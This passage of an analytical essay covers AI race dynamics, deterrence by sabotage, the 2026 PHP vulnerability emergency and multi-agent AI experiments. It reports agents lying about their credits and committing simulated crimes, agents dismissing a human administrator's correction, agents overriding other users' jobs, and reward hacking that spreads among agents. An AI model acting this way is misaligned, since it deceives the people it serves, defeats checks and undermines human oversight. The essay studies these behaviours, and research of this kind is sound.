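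Deciding when to attack may be the hardest part. Hendrycks's preferred trigger is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI replies that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step is an obvious reason to attack, and that waiting for full automation leaves almost no margin for error. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the final stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it lasts months or years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

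The power grid is an imperfect comparison because a government knows when it is attacking one, but an AI company could cross a vague line without noticing while trying to build a better programming assistant.

Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. If it couldn't, nobody would need MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that governments can't base their security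 on that hope, because automated research could quickly turn a short lead into a huge one.

Some critics, such as MIRI, would draw the line for deterrence earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering very large numbers of them in one place, because outsiders can see both. This would also delay some of AI's benefits. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry. A state that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first. In the bargaining example, resilience would keep the established power's chances in the second year from collapsing.

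Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, has urged US agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a South China Morning Post story quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*. MAIM would protect governments from each other but would not change each government's power over its own people. It would also do little about small groups, which may have no large data centre to attack.

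### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Someone who wants the United States to race has to believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions.

China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. If China could steal the research, America would lose much of its lead, and if it couldn't, it would have a reason to attack. AI that improved fast enough to overpower every other military would also leave its makers very little time to learn to control it. If they did control it, a few people would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country.

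Seth Herd had compared the holders of advanced AI to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman think that racing is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives a state these payoffs:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
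| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better whenever q is above one in nine, so a little trust is enough. But this result depends on winning the race being much worse than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Leaders who think they can control superintelligence, and who expect to like the result, may well value racing alone that highly.

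Katzke and Futerman also show why distrust can lead a cautious state to race. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control, so they go ahead. An agreement would change their minds if its inspections were good enough to cut the chance of China building it to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary commercial AI. MIRI's objection to MAIM applies here too, since a model that companies train to write software may also be good at AI research.

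### Race models and the Intelligence Rising games

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a race to build AI affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

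Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as much care as it can without losing, so the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is the level of enmity, or zero if the lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60%.

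More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With complete enmity, the average chance of disaster is then 67% for two teams, 83% for five and 91% for ten. These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team that takes no care is certain to cause a disaster, and it leaves out regulators, treaties and customers who avoid unsafe products. The general pattern, that more competitors raise the risk, is more believable. A close race makes it harder for any one developer to take over, but it also makes each developer less careful.

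Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are. This complicates the case for transparency under MAIM, since an inspector who reports that a rival is only slightly behind gives the leader a reason to cut corners. Inspections that check only whether both sides are keeping to agreed limits would avoid some of this problem.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and AI companies and decide what to research, when to cooperate and when to attack. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on the experience of people who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. They reported that races were destabilising and that cybersecurity was critical. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. According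 to Katzke and Futerman, states that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought such a state would "likely feel justified in launching such attacks" if no treaty protected its independence.

These are facilitators' impressions, not results from a controlled experiment. The game's rules make very powerful AI possible, and players face no real-world consequences for attacking. But Fearon and Powell would predict such attacks from a state that expects to become helpless. In a 2020 paper, the game's designers reported that good endings almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

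## The PHP emergency of October 2026

The threat of sabotage might restrain a few governments, but it does little to restrain thousands of hackers. If many actors have capable AI, order depends on whether defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers use them. In October 2026, this became urgent for much of the web. Researchers working with AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, a free programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, and news of them leaked before the repairs were public. Under the right conditions, either flaw would let a stranger take control of a server.

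### Ten weeks of secret repairs

The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first warning to 2024, when a developer fixing something else noticed signs of one of them. Nobody could show that an attacker could use it. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking other software or causing new problems. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays for some of PHP's development, calls this "a structural failure".

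AI-assisted audits ended the delay. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August it reported that the old problem allowed a serious attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported it later that month. All three were trying to protect PHP, but if several teams could find the same flaw within two weeks, a criminal with similar tools could probably have found it too.

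AI did less to speed up the repair. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors. Someone on the team has to read every report and try to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict. Since 1 July the team had published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The foundation says AI-assisted research has greatly increased the number of reports, although AI also helps to sort them.

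The foundation gave the fixes to large web hosts and software distributors in advance and planned to publish them on 22 October. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies kept spreading after it deleted the original, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Early the next morning Chainguard, one of the distributors, released software containing the fixes before the agreed time, which gave attackers a chance to study them. The PHP project published its emergency fixes later on 21 October.

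Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, still judges that the secrecy largely worked, which seems fair. Rival companies and several governments kept a dangerous secret for most of ten weeks with no one in overall charge. One mistake and one company's decision were enough to end the secrecy.

### Millions of attacks, mostly on the wrong servers

Many organisations shut their sites before anyone had broken into them. The British government took dozens of official websites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*), and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* listed Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the sites affected. The closures did real harm, and they suggest that a credible rumour of a flaw could cause much disruption even if no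 attack succeeded.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Yet *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) found that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attacks. The vice-president of the German cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

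Most attackers were using programs that worked only in a laboratory. Security companies told Greig (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026) that standard protections on real servers were stopping these programs. One firm, VulnCheck, found a way around those protections but said it had been "far from trivial". Its success shows that the protections delayed attackers, but that a skilled one could eventually get around them too.

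By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable to watch what attackers did. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of break-ins beyond that. Adrian Sanabria, who was tracking the incident, knew of no breach at that point and thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were so hard to use.

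Luck seems to explain the outcome of the first week more than fast repairs do. On 22 October, a day after the release, the scanning company Censys counted over 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed version. The count may exaggerate the danger, because some hosts repair an old version without changing its version number, and the biggest hosts had the fixes early. But an easy, reliable attack would still have had plenty of targets that day.

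On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete October repair, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Security journalists were still arguing in December about how bad the emergency had been, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether it had been real or the industry had overreacted. The question is hard to settle because a disaster that people prevented looks much the same afterwards as one that was never likely. Intrusions by a skilled intelligence service might also stay undiscovered for months, or permanently.

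### Why more searching can favour either side

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, greater investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A few soldiers can't guard a long border, so an invader with a few more soldiers can find a gap, but once both armies are large enough the defender can cover the whole line. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the search for software flaws could follow the same pattern.

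Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately, and in each round each side has a 10% chance of finding any flaw it hasn't found yet. The defender repairs everything it finds. After n rounds each side has found a share p = 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the flaws, and the average number known only to the attacker is:

100 × p × (1 − p)

| Rounds of searching by each side | Share of flaws each side has found | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average | Chance the attacker has at least one |
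|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 52% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 11 | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 70 | 99.9% | 0.06 | 6% |

Between one round and seven, the attacker's supply of usable flaws nearly triples. After that, the defender starts to catch up, but an attacker may need only one flaw to get in, and the chance of having one stays close to certain until the defender has found almost every flaw.

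PHP still seems to be in the early rounds. Two critical flaws in October and seven fixes in November don't suggest that searchers are running out of flaws to find. The example also assumes a program that never changes, whereas developers keep adding code to PHP, which brings new flaws.

A bigger problem is that a repair protects only the servers whose owners install it. On a server that nobody updates, the attacker can use every flaw it has found. In the example, the attacker has 10 flaws after one round, 52 after seven and more than 99 after fifty, so extra searching makes this server less safe, however hard the defender works. Publishing a repair can increase the danger, because attackers can use it to work out where the flaw is. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the October fix. Many run versions that the project no longer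 supports.

The outlook for software is therefore better for large, well-run organisations than for everyone else. A bank can use AI to find flaws and install fixes within hours, but a small town's website may depend on a contractor who left years ago. AI could eventually do that contractor's job too, which would extend the defender's advantage in the later rounds to many more people. Someone would still have to pay for the shared work. Whittaker notes that the number of PHP contributors has barely grown while reports of flaws have increased, and that large technology companies that depend on PHP contribute too little.

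### A head start for the defenders

The defenders in the PHP incident had some of the best AI tools first, so it is a poor test of what happens when everyone has powerful AI. The PHP Foundation had scanned the code earlier in the year with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, and it checked reported attacks with a specialised OpenAI tool. Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI programme to repair open-source software. The developers of the most capable models decided who got help, and PHP was among the projects they chose.

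Such a head start lasts only until open-weight models catch up. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity than the roughly four months it had estimated for AI in general. The PHP repair took 71 days from the first August reports to release, so a lead of six or seven months would allow time for a similar repair and leave about four months to find the flaw. That margin is useful, but a slow institution can use up the whole lead before it starts work. The security team had already spent far longer than four months arguing about the same problem after 2024.

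The lead also doesn't hold against every attacker. An intelligence service might have its own advanced models, and a criminal can try to trick a commercial model into helping. Amazon detected attempts to use the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the public release. Whittaker suggests that these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, but nobody has established which.

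In the lag-attack-defence model, the leader uses its lead time to attack, but in the PHP case several leading companies used theirs to defend, presumably because they had customers and reputations to protect and nothing to gain from breaking the web. The incident is some evidence that many actors would cooperate against a common danger. It also supports releasing dangerous capabilities to defenders first, which requires somebody to control who gets them. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone received the same model on the same day, and no evidence about how those companies would behave if one of them could win everything by attacking.

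### Naam and Buterin on wide access

Ramez Naam wants AI to spread widely. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) compares a "Singleton" world, where the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" world, where nearly everyone has access to capable AI from many sources. Naam expects accidents and crimes in the Plural world, but he thinks billions of people with AI could check each other and a decentralised system could survive the failure of any part.

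Naam argues mostly from history. Plural societies have done more for freedom and welfare than those where power was concentrated, and excessive concentration of power led to some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. Fear of runaway AI, by contrast, rests largely on thought experiments. Naam therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different enough to justify giving up the arrangement that has worked before.

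The historical case against concentrated power is strong, but the plural societies that Naam admires have always restricted access to some things. They have licensed explosives, guarded uranium and kept dangerous germs in secure laboratories. Rod Deyo, a reader, made a similar point in a reply asking Naam to imagine a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam is right that past technologies have improved life on average, but an average is a poor guide to a rare event that could kill most people. Demanding strong evidence of such an event before acting is risky if the first clear evidence would be the event itself.

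Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares Naam's fear of concentrated power but doesn't expect wide access to be enough. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He called this "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples include clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, mathematical proof that software works as intended, and tools that help people judge whether online claims are true. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free and decentralised by making it hard to conquer.

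Defences of this kind protect people without monitoring them, so they avoid the surveillance that Herd feared would concentrate power again. Cleaner air reduces the spread of a germ no matter who released it, and proven software resists hackers even if nobody has identified them. With enough of these defences, a society could tolerate more actors with powerful AI.

Much of this is slow and expensive, though. Developers can't easily prove that a language like PHP is safe, since it is decades old and a great deal of other software depends on its quirks. Filters for every school and office would take years to install. Companies also have more reason to build what customers will pay for than what protects strangers. Buterin's programme therefore needs governments or donors to pay for defences before the attacks exist.

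Buterin has acknowledged that defensive technology might come too late. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested making people legally liable for harm their AI causes. If that wasn't enough, he suggested giving international bodies a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need regular signatures from several such bodies to keep running. This is a striking proposal from an advocate of decentralisation, because it would put everyone's most powerful machines under shared control.

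### One field where defence fails

Critics objected to cousin_it that defence has to succeed in every field where failure would be catastrophic, and the same objection applies to Naam and Buterin. Suppose there are ten such fields, and defence has a 95% chance of staying ahead in each, independently of the others. The chance that it stays ahead in all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even at 99% per field, there is about a 10% chance of disaster. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a good record in one field doesn't show that defence will succeed overall. Herd's argument that whoever attacks first would win requires a weakness in only one field.

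Most software failures are recoverable, unless an attack shuts off power or water for too long. Owners can disconnect a hacked website and restore it from a backup. Biology is the exception people worry about most. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, and they can't be disconnected like a website while they wait. Until they are vaccinated, they remain vulnerable, like a server that never gets updated. Buterin's air filters would help because they don't depend on knowing which germ is spreading.

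In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues directly tested whether AI makes biological work easier for beginners. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate from the combined results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a decrease to more than a doubling.

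The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because good written advice didn't make up for a lack of practical skill. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested beginners, and a trained biologist might gain more from AI because they already have the practical skill and lack only specialised knowledge.

More than a year of progress has made the result a poor guide to current AI. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold for biology, which concerns help with known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and they don't measure how novices perform in a laboratory. They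 do mean that Anthropic no longer relies on its models being too weak to help.

Anthropic can still restrict or withdraw its own models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. If open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do in cybersecurity, one as capable as Opus 5.5 would be available to anyone by the spring of 2027. The biology lag is a guess, because the gap was measured in cybersecurity and developers could remove dangerous biological knowledge before releasing a model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

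## Emergence World and other simulated AI societies

Although AI found the PHP flaws, people managed the response. In a many-actor world, AI agents (models that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or making payments) might do much of this work themselves and deal directly with agents that serve other owners. Researchers have begun to test whether groups of agents can keep order. AI plays every part in most of these experiments, unlike in the Intelligence Rising games, where people played the governments and companies.

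### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each ran all ten agents in one town. The fifth town had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

The town has more than 40 places to visit, and the agents have over 120 tools for things like walking, messaging, blogging, paying each other and voting. Some tools work only in one place, so an agent has to go to the library to do research. Each agent also keeps memories, a diary and notes on its relationships.

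An agent's energy runs down constantly, and it needs credits to recharge. It starts with three credits and can earn more by describing its achievements to the other agents, who vote on grants. It can also beg for credits or steal them. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero or the others vote to remove it. Proposals can change the constitution, move credits around or create new agents, and they pass if 70% of the agents support them.

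The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the software allows all three. Every agent has a need for "influence", and its instructions list punching and intimidating others as ways to satisfy it, though they add that violence is a crime. One agent's role is to "manufacture productive conflict". These instructions may partly explain why some towns were violent.

### Survival, crimes and votes

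The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, the announcement by Emergence AI, which ran the experiment. The voting figures for the Grok and mixed towns come from Gizmodo.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Between 55% and 85% in favour |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% approval |
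| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | Some proposals, but no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) | 59 proposals, 63% approval |

The paper confirms the figures for the Claude town, but the 98% is the share of votes in favour, not a share of proposals. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported all 332 votes as favourable, when about 325 were. Gizmodo may have made a similar mistake by treating 80% and 63% as the share of proposals that passed, since both numbers fit the range that Emergence AI gives for votes in favour.

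The total for the mixed town is less certain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. By either total, the mixed town had far fewer crimes than the Gemini town and more than the Grok town.

The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, yet every Grok agent died and every Gemini agent survived, so crime alone doesn't explain the Grok town's collapse. One Grok agent broadcast that it was dying and needed a credit when it already had about 15, and it never recharged. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules but neglected to keep themselves alive. The collapses of the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns look at least partly like failures of basic upkeep, which is different from the war Herd fears.

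The Gemini town more closely resembles the feared outcome in which no settled order forms. Its crimes were still increasing on the last day, but nobody had died. A punch or a four-hour fire in this town usually didn't kill anyone, and disorder can last a long time if attacks are rarely fatal.

### The same models in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules among copies of itself and among other models.

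| Model | Rule-breaking actions in its own town | Rule-breaking actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on what the agents around it do. If they are right, a company that tests its model in isolation can't tell how it will behave among other companies' models.

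The Claude result got the most attention, but it consists of three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade may have picked up bad norms from its neighbours, or it may have been retaliating for the fires. Kade faced no such provocation in the all-Claude town, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

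Grok's improvement is much larger. Calmer neighbours may have restrained the Grok agents, but their roles also differed between the towns. Grok agents filled all ten roles in the all-Grok town, so one of them was told to manufacture conflict. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that role, and the Grok agents were a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. Roles don't explain everything, though, because the Gemini agent with the conflict role committed only three of the mixed town's crimes, while Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of them.

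Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died. The town's government voted to remove Mira, one of the two main offenders, with Mira casting the deciding vote.

### A town that almost always voted yes

The Claude town was the only one with no crime and no deaths. Its agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. By the end, they had added 32 articles to the constitution. They cast only about seven votes against proposals, although their instructions told them not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Emergence AI suspects they were rubber-stamping.

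The voting system may explain some of this. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal passed automatically once six other agents backed it. The 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each, which suggests that voting often ended before all the agents had voted, including some who might have objected.

Ten copies of a model probably also judge most proposals the same way, so their ten votes would contain little more information than one. The town's agents agreed easily, but they never had to settle a serious dispute among agents that wanted different things, as rival AI powers would have to.

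The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they weren't always honest. The researchers checked the agents' messages against the record of credits and found 18 cases in which a Claude agent falsely claimed to be short of credits, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down, when it still had some. The count exaggerates the difference between towns, because one lie to five neighbours counts as five cases.

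Agreement among agents can also weaken human control. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents work on shared goals and can talk to people. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, and when people told them it didn't exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. In another case, the agents voted one agent out of a game after it had a technical failure. A human administrator confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand. The administrators could presumably have overruled the agents or shut them down, but that would be harder if the agents ran an army or a power grid.

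### How far the towns resemble rival AI powers

All five towns were many-actor worlds, in the sense that each agent had its own memories, role and credits, and seven agents could vote to remove any other. This includes the Claude town, whose ten agents were copies of one model. The towns differed in how similar the actors were, so comparing the Claude town with the mixed town doesn't compare a single controller with many actors.

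Copies of a model don't always choose as a group what each would choose alone. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, describes a study in which randomly paired copies of a model tried to choose the same word. Groups sometimes settled on the word that their members had disfavoured when asked individually. For one pair of words, this happened with Meta's Llama model only in groups of six or more. A ruler who governed through thousands of copies of an obedient AI might therefore get decisions that no single copy would have made.

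Uniformity didn't reliably bring order in Emergence World either. Two of the four single-model towns died out, and a third had the most crime of any town. Uniformity sometimes makes coordination harder, because identical agents tend to make the same choice when they need to make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of nine agents that had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when every agent saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.3 when each saw a different one. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a way to make different choices. They didn't help agents running on Haiku, which made the same choice whatever numbers they saw.

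The researchers also used small, cheap models, because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. Agents running on better models would probably remember to recharge. The researchers ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern, but published figures from only one run of each, so we can't tell how much of the difference between, say, the Grok and mixed towns was chance. Akkil and colleagues say that the results don't support a ranking of the models.

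The most important difference is that no agent in these towns could gain a decisive advantage. The agents couldn't invent a new weapon or build a more capable AI, so the experiment doesn't test Herd's argument that the first attacker would win. The towns also had no human residents whose power could be measured. At most, the towns show how agents treat each other under one set of rules.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

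*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to comparing one controller with many actors. Several users made competing requests for something scarce, such as computing time or a doctor's appointments. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users, while in others each user had their own agent and the agents could communicate. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models, usually with 20 runs of each scenario.

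The groups did worse than the coordinator in all four kinds of task. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

| Task | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
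| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | Patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

The fourth task involved group orders and bookings, such as a shared meal. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the groups did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but often placed the order before the message reached it.

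In the computing task, inaction was a bigger problem than outright conflict. When the group grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group can thus do better in total because some agents override others, even though some users have their jobs cancelled.

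Groups could beat the coordinator when they had the right rules. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. In the code task, the group reached 97% once its members knew the order of priorities and a lead agent told them which change to drop. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead, as long as they knew the priorities.

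Different tasks also needed different fixes. A lead agent that directed the others helped a great deal with the computing budget. For group orders, letting only a lead place them made almost no difference, but blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages helped. With Opus 5, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded when rerun with this check, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

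These results support the view that many actors need common rules, but not necessarily one actor in control. They also show that giving each person a loyal AI representative wouldn't automatically produce good decisions for the group. However, the researchers wrote the rules and imposed them from outside. Rival companies or governments would first have to agree on the rules, and some might do better by refusing.

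The coordinator is also an unrealistic model of a ruler, because it knew everyone's requests, had no interests of its own and tried to help all the users. cousin_it's objection to a single ruler was that nothing would make the ruler behave this way. The study shows what a group can lose by dividing the work, but it doesn't test the risks of trusting one agent with everything.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

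Agents can neglect safety even when they share a goal and an owner. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, in which one agent managed eight programming agents running on the same model. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

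Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving more patients and keeping costs down. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even a program that treated only those 27 would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient.

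Teams tended to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for the older Opus 4.1. A more capable model doesn't always have a larger gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

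The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident assumes that somebody else will help. Each programmer worked on its own part, and team members were less likely to test the complete program. If they found that it would miss sick patients, they were also less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

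Several remedies were unreliable, including having the agents review each other's work and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for enforcing them, with permission to change anyone's code. With this change, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 32 percentage points higher than an ordinary team did, compared with 24 points higher for a single agent.

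This kind of order depends on giving one agent authority over the others. A company can easily do this by appointing a safety lead, which it can replace if it does badly. Independent companies or countries would have to accept an inspector with authority over their work, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1946. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models working for the same owner, so their remedy might work less well between models from different developers.

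### How cheating spreads

Bad behaviour can spread among agents that would mostly follow the rules if they worked alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty.

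When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

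Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats cheated too. They could still learn how from the rejected code. When the system had first accepted a cheat, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

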